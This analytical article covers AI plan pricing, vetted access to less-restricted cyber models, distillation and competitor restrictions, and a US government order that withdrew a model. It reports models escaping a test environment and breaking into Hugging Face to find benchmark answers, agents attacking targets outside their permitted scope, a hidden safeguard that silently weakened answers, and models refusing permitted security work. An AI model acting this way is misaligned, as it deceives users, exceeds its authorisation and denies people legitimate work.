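Astra also uses up the allowance faster than weaker models do. At launch, a Plus subscriber's allowance covered 5 to 45 messages to Astra or about 10 to 100 to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the investment platform INDmoney. By December, the same allowance as 5 to 45 Astra messages covered 15 to 160 messages to GPT-6.1 Sol or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. Each Astra message therefore used as much of the allowance as about three Sol messages or about seventy Luna messages. This discourages people from using the flagship for small jobs without forbidding it.

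### Better terms for heavy users

In the autumn both companies improved their expensive plans. Anthropic was the first to add API credits, which let subscribers build their own software on Claude. Soha reports that from 7 October the $100 plan included $100 of credits a month and the $200 plan included $200, though subscribers could not spend them in Claude Code or on extra use of the Claude apps. The credits equal the subscription fee, so a Max subscriber who can use them gets the fee's full value back. At Fable 5.2's price, $100 buys 2.5 million output tokens.

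Three weeks later, on 28 October, OpenAI announced promotional API credits for eligible Pro and Business subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The next day it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 plans. It also cancelled a cut to the $200 plan that it had announced by email a month earlier. Subscribers who already had the higher allowance kept it, and everyone else on that plan received it too.

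On 30 October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra. Weekly limits stayed the same (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). The change lets people use their allowance in long sessions but doesn't give them more of it. The plan's old name, Max 20x, was somewhat misleading, since its weekly limit was only ten times Pro's.

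OpenAI's API credits may have been a direct response to a competitor. Anthropic, however, was probably working on Ultra before OpenAI doubled its allowances, since otherwise it would have had only one day to design and announce a new plan structure. OpenAI's cancelled cut looks most like a reaction to competition. OpenAI had already told customers about the cut, then gave up the savings a month later, and its announcement gave no sign that it had misjudged the cost.

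The $20 plans got none of this. OpenAI said Plus usage was unchanged, and Anthropic's API credits excluded Pro. Heavy users are expensive to serve, but they pay five or ten times as much and are quick to try a rival's tools. Subscribers who never reach the limit wouldn't notice a higher one.

### The November price cuts

API prices show the effect of competition more clearly than plans do, because both companies publish exact figures. On 1 September, Anthropic kept Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, although it cut some other costs, Axios reported. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same prices, even though Artificial Analysis at first scored it five points below Fable 5.1, as Willison noted.

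On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, 20% less than Astra cost at the time. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices.

Falling costs must have made these cuts easier. When OpenAI launched cheaper versions of its smaller models in September, it said it was passing on savings from improvements in caching and in running the models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. But each company probably also looked at what the other was charging, since their models and hardware differ and costs alone are unlikely to have led both to the same two prices twice in three months.

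OpenAI charges more than Anthropic for cached input, at $0.40 per million tokens compared with $0.20. It narrowed the gap by cutting its price 60% from $1, but Fable still has a price advantage in long sessions where the model repeatedly reuses the same material.

The effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does on a task, can affect the cost of a job more than the price per token does. Franzen reports results from FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a model's code is good enough to add to a real project. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its High setting. Opus 5.5, whose tokens cost half as much, cost $12.82 per task at its maximum setting and got nearly the same score. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below.

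OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost is less impressive than it sounds. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one called xhigh. On FrontierCode, Fable costs 6.7 times as much at maximum as at High. The ratio may differ on Agents' Last Exam, but if it were the same, Astra would cost about a third as much as Fable at High, which would still be a large saving. The score comparison is also flawed, because Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. The leaderboard had left out nine in which a fallback model answered.

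The November cuts give a Claude Pro user who buys credits 25% more Fable for the same money. Anthropic also offered some extra Fable use for a limited time after the launch. OpenAI told its subscribers that the new models would finish more work within their existing limits because they write fewer tokens, and on its own test of professional projects Astra used 22% fewer. Both companies kept their plan prices at $20, $100 and $200 a month, so a subscriber comparing them has to work out which models each plan includes and how quickly each model uses up the allowance.

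## Who can get the version with fewer restrictions?

Customers who want looser safety filters on a flagship model have to tell Anthropic or OpenAI who they are and what they work on. Paying for a larger plan does not loosen the filters. By late 2026, an independent security researcher could get some less restricted access within days. But Anthropic let only organisations use its models to develop exploits, and OpenAI gave its strongest cybersecurity model to a handful of customers first.

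### How an application works

A researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software may find that Fable keeps passing her questions to Opus. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, she can apply from any paid plan, including the $20 Pro plan. She describes her work, accepts the terms and shows a passport or other official photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. It aims to answer within two days, and if it turns her down, she can try again after a week.

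In September 2026, Anthropic emailed an applicant at the company Fintable to say it had adjusted the safeguards on their accounts to allow the uses they had described (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). The programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models at the time, but since October it has also covered Mythos. Mythos follows the same plan rules as Fable, so our researcher would have to buy usage credits to use it on Pro.

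An individual can get only the lowest of three tiers. The other two are mainly for red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Who may apply | Kinds of work | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
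| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Red teams must provide much more evidence than our researcher. A company's own team has to document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A security firm can qualify with a single recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a recently published flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence such as a redacted report from a recent job. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access.

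Organisations must also formally confirm that they protect their accounts. For Defense Access, they need multi-factor login and must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login. Red teams already need this, along with background checks and devices the organisation controls. If a red team exceeds its 75 seats, all of its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit.

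Anthropic approves both the customer and the intended use. By default, customers may work only on their own organisation's code and systems, or look for flaws independently under the rules of a bug bounty. A security firm needs further approval for each service it offers to clients. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and several other uses at every tier. It normally keeps the traffic to check for misuse, and can withdraw access if it finds any.

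OpenAI's conditions are similar. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, legal attestations, monitoring and limits on permitted uses. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account. Under an earlier version of the programme, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. OpenAI still blocked approved users from stealing login details or attacking other people's systems.

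### Anthropic's move from chosen partners to open applications

The first users of Mythos Preview got access through Project Glasswing, which had no systematic way to apply. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Forrester's figure of 150 may have counted only organisations that joined after the launch, since the programme began with about 50.

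Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the June expansion added power, water and telecom companies and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists the company's next priorities as more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

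When Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September, it announced a more regular route to Mythos. The blogger Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that customers would get access through the Cyber Verification Program and a new Life Sciences Verification Program. Liu, who had already joined OpenAI's equivalent programme, applied to the cyber programme, which began to cover Mythos the following month.

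The two programmes lift different safeguards. When Anthropic first described its plans for biology in June, it intended to give a small number of researchers a model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones still on. The cyber programme lifts the cybersecurity filters and keeps the others, so an approved security team still can't ask Mythos about research biology. The restrictions on Mythos therefore depend on which approval the customer has.

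Since August, companies on Claude Enterprise plans have also been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, but they can't talk to the model. The customer chooses the code, Mythos examines it, and the product lists any flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve every fix. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively use whichever models they already have.

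Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk, because an attacker can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A user who can only receive patches has much less opportunity to do that. But a list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so Anthropic intends the scans for code the customer owns. That rule may be hard to enforce for open-source software, which anyone can copy.

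### Why OpenAI trains separate models

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, and in May it gave some members a limited preview of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026). OpenAI released the full version on 22 June, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). In August it divided access into two tiers and released GPT-5.6-Cyber.

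A request can fail because a filter outside the model blocks it or because OpenAI trained the model to refuse it. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filter from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models with extra training in cybersecurity, including training to refuse less.

Anthropic, by contrast, only adjusts the safeguards around an existing model. The refusals it trained into the model remain, and Anthropic warns approved customers that the model may still refuse permitted work.

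OpenAI's method removes more refusals but takes longer. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out a month after Sol's general release. GPT-6 Cyber came out two months after GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra twelve days after that. Security teams may have to choose between the newest general model and an older one that refuses fewer of their requests.

### What OpenAI's refusal test measured

In August OpenAI published a test of how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login or gaining higher permissions on a system.

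| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filter helped with only one request in 200. Sol itself refused nearly all the others, so for this kind of work nearly all the improvement came from the extra training. A similar test of Mythos would show how much Anthropic's customers lose by keeping the ordinary model's refusals.

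The improvement between the two cyber models matters especially because a real job involves many requests. If a job needs five requests, each with the same independent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 6% with GPT-5.5-Cyber (0.573^5) and 77% with GPT-5.6-Cyber (0.95^5). In practice, refusals probably cluster in certain jobs, and researchers can reword a request, but the calculation shows why users of the older model complained of persistent refusals.

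Daybreak Blue may be useful despite the 2%. OpenAI built the test around the work that its general models refuse, whereas Blue is for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to a break-in. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Removing the filter may help these defenders a great deal with everyday work that the test leaves out.

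The test also can't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber can tell an authorised tester from a criminal, because a model that answered everybody would score 100%. To deal with that problem, OpenAI relies on checks before and after it grants access. Its announcement doesn't give the number of requests in the test, so it is hard to say how precise the percentages are.

Refusing fewer requests also doesn't make a model better at the work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. But Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test when each model had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. A team whose work Sol doesn't refuse may be better off with Blue.

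### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, it was the company's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and only a few approved Red customers could use it at first. OpenAI planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on the same day. So until then, even approval for the higher tier had not guaranteed access to the company's best model.

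ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even under Daybreak Blue. This result is more informative than the August one because the model had to make each exploit work. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which suggests that there were about 20. On ExploitGym, it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

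According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, also beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks when Astra does not refuse. The advantage is sometimes modest. For example, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test of website security, and Astra found 32%.

OpenAI rates the new model Critical for cybersecurity, one level above its predecessor. Such a model can be dangerous even if every customer is honest. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both running with reduced refusals, escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the models were looking for the answers to ExploitGym. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI.

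OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set, and the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model was also supposed to be more careful about what users intend. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something outside its permitted targets in about 1 test in 18, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in about 1 in 1,400. That is a large improvement, but an agent that works for days will have many opportunities to go wrong.

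Google began more cautiously, with a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly. By November it was also offering vetted defenders a much stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without its cybersecurity guardrails. Shao reports that they get it through the Fairwind Program. Google's approach with Argon is closer to Anthropic's, since Google is removing safeguards from a general model.

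### Have defenders benefited?

The argument for vetted access is that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers get equally good tools. OpenAI's results suggest that many flaws remain to be found. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to discover 81 serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla soon began fixing them. The researchers also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 exploits with the same testing system.

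The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA cites. That is about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. A criminal group or government could easily afford a similar project, so it matters a great deal who gets such a model first.

But OpenAI's own staff did this work, and they could have done it without giving any customers access. The evidence that customers need access is more anecdotal. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI published that comment to promote the model, and SpecterOps is one of its partners. Still, outside specialists could plausibly find problems that OpenAI's staff would miss, particularly in private systems that OpenAI can't see.

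Finding flaws also helps only if somebody fixes them. When OpenAI announced the Linux results, it had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a sudden influx of reports could overwhelm them. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help open-source projects, including by automating repairs.

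### Who is left out?

Large firms have had the easiest access. Anthropic chose its first partners partly for the damage that an attack on them could do. That is a good reason to start with Apple or a national power company, but it leaves out most smaller firms. OpenAI named sixteen companies in its partner programme in August, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and Cisco. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) explains that these firms can use the models on clients' systems, but the clients never get the models. The safeguards on each job depend on the contract.

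Many clients are probably better off hiring a security firm that uses GPT-5.6-Cyber than having the model themselves. A small hospital with no security specialists, for example, couldn't do much with it. Milan Patel of the security company Sophos described the programme as serving "organizations unable to deploy these models on their own."

Small security firms and independent researchers, who have the skills but have to compete with the named partners, benefit much less. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a testing firm needs either a recognised credential or two certified testers, so a one-person firm without the credential can't qualify. Individuals can't apply for that tier at all. OpenAI's stated rules are more open and let individuals apply for both Blue and Red. In November the company began letting more independent researchers test Astra through Blue, though some researchers still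 find Blue's limits too tight.

Admission figures are hard to compare across companies. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, whereas Anthropic's figure of about 200 counts organisations and dates from June. Neither figure includes the number of rejected applicants, which would be the best measure of whether small teams are losing out.

The evidence on whether foreign researchers can get access is mixed. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, and Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards from individual applicants. But most countries presumably had no member, and the US government helps decide who gets Specialized Access. A foreign power company might hesitate to describe its weak points in an application that the US government will help review.

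### Can access leak?

Identity checks and stored records should make misuse easier to trace. If an approved tester attacks somebody, the developer has the tester's name, stated purpose and requests on file. That should deter professionals with careers to lose, but not attackers who use stolen logins, as some have already done with Anthropic accounts, because the records would name the account's owner instead.

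The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved people, and attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year. That would be 15 compromised accounts a year, and one might be enough to do serious damage. Hardware keys and short-lived API keys reduce the chance that any given account is compromised, and Anthropic's seat limits reduce the number of accounts.

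Admitting more small teams would make the system fairer, but some of the new accounts would be at firms where nobody is responsible for account security. Products such as Claude Security partly avoid this problem, because a thief who breaks into an account can request a scan but can't tell Mythos to write an attack. These products are much less useful to an independent researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous, since that usually means writing the exploit.

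## When do restrictions protect the developer from competitors?

Two of Fable's safeguards apply to people building their own AI models. One makes it harder to copy Fable, and the other limits its help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic gives safety reasons for both, but a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals might have introduced the same safeguards.

### Copying a model through its answers

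A rival can distil Fable by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model to answer in the same way. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* objects to competitors doing this without permission, because it can give them powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

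Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost $1.6 million at Fable 5's launch price, not counting the questions. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model from scratch, although distillation replaces only part of that work.

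Copying is also hard to spot. If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 10,000 accounts, each account would have 1,600, which a busy programmer might send in a few months. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's classifier would flag requests that were part of a distillation attempt, but it did not say how the classifier would recognize them. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. A distiller therefore still receives good training data, though from a weaker model, and can tell from the notices which answers to discard.

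Anthropic's safety argument is that somebody could release a copy of Fable without safeguards. This argument is strongest when the copier publishes the copy's weights. But Fable's other classifiers already send most questions about hacking and research biology to Opus, so a distiller would collect few of Fable's most dangerous answers and would mainly copy general skills such as reasoning and programming. Anthropic accepts that the danger is indirect, but it still seems serious for cybersecurity, because a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at attacking software too. General skills are less closely linked to biological weapons.

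Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing copies of its models, since a cheap copy would take customers from it. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks Anthropic has not shared enough facts about Chinese distillation for its claims to be fully believable. He has little sympathy for the company if the Chinese developers only paid for ordinary answers. He guesses that they used tricks to extract the models' reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and that preventing this completely would make the models less intelligent. If he is right, protecting its models better would leave Anthropic with a worse product to sell.

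Others question whether distillation is bad at all, though their arguments don't show that a distilled model without safeguards would be safe. Variant's *License to Distill* calls distillation a key check on a monopoly over the best AI, because it lets a challenger build a competitive model with far fewer resources. Variant is an investment firm, so it may profit from such challengers. IPKat's *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on an intellectual property blog, suggests that Anthropic's statement about distillation also helps the company tighten its control over how customers use its services.

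Anthropic's complaint looks hypocritical given its own record. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement is a reason to doubt Anthropic's commitment to other people's intellectual property, but it is irrelevant to the safety argument.

### Weaker answers without a warning

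Anthropic did not mention the hidden safeguard on AI development in Fable 5's launch post, but described it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The safeguard weakened Fable's help with "frontier LLM development", work on the most advanced language models. Examples included building the systems that run the first and largest stage of training, linking many machines for training, and designing AI chips.

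Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers as they built systems as risky as its own, possibly without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop a company willing to break them.

According to the same document, Mythos 5 is well below the level at which it could automate AI research. Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, and saw no sustained AI-driven doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz sees a tension between this finding and a safeguard against accelerating rivals. The two could be compatible, since a model might save a rival's engineers a day a week without doubling anybody's pace, but the safeguard would then be preventing a fairly modest speed-up.

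Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original wording that Willison (2026) quotes. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they accounted for all of the affected traffic and each used Fable as much as the average customer, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 / 0.1). If they used it ten times as much as average, the share would have been at least 3%.

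As mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the 0.03% also measures only how often the safeguard acted, not how often it acted on the wrong person.

Anthropic hid the safeguard because a visible one is easier to evade. If users get a notice whenever they trigger a classifier, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To compensate, the developer has to block a wider range of requests, so it blocks harmless ones more often. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had let it target requests more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives.

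Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers began to protest within hours of the launch on 9 June. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic gave in late the following evening. The company made the fallback to Opus 4.8 visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

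Critics had objected to the secrecy, the effect on harmless research, and a leading company deciding who may build competing models. Anthropic's change fully addressed only the secrecy.

### Was it wrong to hide the limit?

Almost everyone who commented thought so, including people who often defend Anthropic. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. AINews (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed the importance of avoiding manipulation by AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage" and, according to Goldman, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

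Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned by definition. Anthropic's risk assessment partly supports this, since it lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned model might do harm. The hidden safeguard deliberately made Fable do a mild version of this.

Mowshowitz understood why Anthropic had hidden the safeguard, but thought the company had ignored the effect on everybody else. Suppose the safeguard weakens 3 answers in 10,000, while the people behind another 300 requests wrongly suspect that it has weakened theirs. They have to check the answers more carefully or ask another model. A visible safeguard that acts ten times as often would interrupt 30 requests in 10,000, but everyone else would know they had received Fable's best answer.

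He also pointed out that every AI company limits some answers in ways users can't see, for example by training a model to avoid sexual or violent material. But such training normally affects all users of a model alike. With the hidden safeguard, two customers could pay the same price for the same model and get answers of different quality, and the one with the worse answers wouldn't know.

Hiding the limit might not have worked well against the rivals that worried Anthropic most. A large company could compare Fable with other models on tasks with measurable results, such as making training code run faster, and notice that Fable did suspiciously badly. A graduate student with a small budget would be more likely to assume that the task was hard.

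Anthropic answered this objection by switching to a visible fallback. Mowshowitz praised the company for reversing course within two days without first defending the mistake, and he reports that Ball also thought it had quickly done the right thing.

### Did it affect harmless research?

Anthropic said the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). But frontier development is hard to separate from other AI research. A university group studying how training affects a model's honesty may need much of the same software as a company building a commercial rival. Critics feared that academics would be unable to test Fable properly or use it for AI research in the public interest (Understanding AI).

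Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. Most such projects were probably outside the safeguard's stated target, since they don't involve training a leading language model. But researchers couldn't check this in June because Anthropic had given only a few examples of what it would restrict.

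The change probably made this worse at first, because a visible safeguard had to block more harmless requests. One reader of Lambert's newsletter said that Fable had flagged a question about why few people had followed up an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward). It isn't clear which classifier was responsible.

But researchers could now see the mistakes, report them and use another model for the blocked work. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert wrote that he could now test Fable in his own work and see whether it was restricting him. He still thought Anthropic should have set up a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguard. According to AINews, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar proposal for people working on safety and security, which included identity checks and monitoring.

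Anthropic already planned vetted access for biologists, but its statement about the change did not offer anything similar to AI researchers. One difficulty is that academics publish their methods, so if Fable helped a university find a much cheaper way to train models, every rival could read about it. Identity checks might stop a company from posing as a university, but they wouldn't prevent this. A programme for people who test models or study their behaviour would carry less of this risk than one for people inventing better training methods.

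### Who may build a rival model?

Some critics objected to the restriction even if Anthropic applied it openly and accurately. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and said the secrecy had reduced his trust in the company more than the restriction alone would have. But he argued that science depends on many independent people testing each other's ideas, so it can't advance inside a single company.

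Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group Fast.ai, attacked the safety argument. If the aim is to slow down AI development, he wrote, the company with the best model should stop using it for that work and let everybody else have access. Others would then catch up, and power would be less concentrated. Anthropic was doing the opposite, since its staff use Mythos 5 in their own AI research. Howard was arguing that Anthropic's policy didn't match its stated aim, though he does not want to slow AI development himself.

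Howard's alternative wouldn't necessarily stop progress either. With the leader's help, a rival could catch up and overtake it, which would make the best model in the world better than before. More companies would also have very powerful models, including some with weak safeguards, which is what Anthropic says it fears. But Howard is right that Anthropic's policy slows only other people. The policy reduces overall risk if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back, and outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

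Mowshowitz sees nothing wrong with the restriction, even if the motive is partly commercial. He thinks a company may reasonably refuse to let competitors use its best product to build their own. Greenblatt is more cautious, saying that blocking work on the most advanced models could be reasonable in principle.

The visible fallback did not resolve this dispute, because Anthropic kept the restriction. The company defended it as standard in the industry and cited national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode that advantage.

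### Contracts that forbid competing models

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers from using its services to develop competing products, including by developing or training AI models. A strict reading could cover much ordinary machine learning. For example, someone who uses Claude to adapt a small open-weight model for sorting emails might technically break the rule, though Anthropic seems very unlikely to object.

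OpenAI's terms have long had a similar rule that bars customers from using its models' output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its business terms have included exceptions, such as one for training a classifier that the customer doesn't sell or share.

These rules cover more than distillation. If a start-up asks a model to fix a bug in its training code, it has used the model to build a competitor, even though none of the model's answers go into its training data. But while a classifier can block anyone, a contract mainly restrains companies that take contracts seriously and that a developer can find and sue. Mowshowitz thinks terms of service and account bans are almost useless against foreign adversaries. The companies that obey the rules are therefore probably not the ones whose carelessness worries Anthropic most.

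### A test for self-serving restrictions

One way to test a developer's claim that it restricts rivals because they might be careless is to ask whether it would still want the restriction if those rivals were as careful as it is. If it would, carelessness can't be the whole reason. This test doesn't help with filters on biology or hacking, where the danger comes from the customer and would exist even if every AI company were careful.

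The contract terms most clearly protect the developer from competitors, because they make no exception for a rival with good safeguards. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities and vets customers who want access to the riskiest ones, but Anthropic's terms still bar OpenAI's engineers from using Fable to build the next GPT. OpenAI's terms place the same restriction on Anthropic.

The restriction on distillation probably fails this test too. If a rival copied Fable and added equally good safeguards, Anthropic's main safety argument would disappear, but Anthropic would surely still object, because it would lose customers to a company that had avoided much of the cost of development. The safety argument could still be true, since many real copies might have poor safeguards, but Anthropic would probably have built a distillation classifier even without it.

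The safeguard on AI development is harder to judge. Anthropic was concerned that rivals might lack safeguards and that AI might advance too quickly. If rivals were equally careful, only the first concern would go away. But a company worried about the overall pace would also have a reason to limit its own use of the model, and Anthropic exempted itself. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested a further commercial reason for the safeguard: if Anthropic trained Fable on its internal documents, the model might reveal valuable trade secrets to anyone building a competitor. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would give Anthropic a reason to restrict even the most careful rival.

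The test is more revealing when applied to a careful American developer, because Anthropic might want to restrict even a very careful Chinese one for national security reasons unrelated to its own sales. Anthropic could show that safety was its main concern by letting outside developers with strong safeguards apply for an exemption, even if they competed with it.

A restriction can fail this test and still be legitimate, since companies don't normally have to help their competitors. But the reason for a restriction affects how much inconvenience other users should accept. A researcher might tolerate sometimes being blocked by mistake if the restriction keeps careless people from using a dangerous model, but has much less reason to tolerate it if the restriction only protects Anthropic's market share.

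## What changed when the US government stepped into release decisions?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model. That month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its flagship and persuaded OpenAI to delay its own. No law since then has required developers to get official permission, but they now know that the government can suddenly make them withdraw a product.

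### The order of 12 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. Developers could show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

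Ten days later the government turned to compulsion anyway, under a different law. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the report on a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

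On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This applied to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

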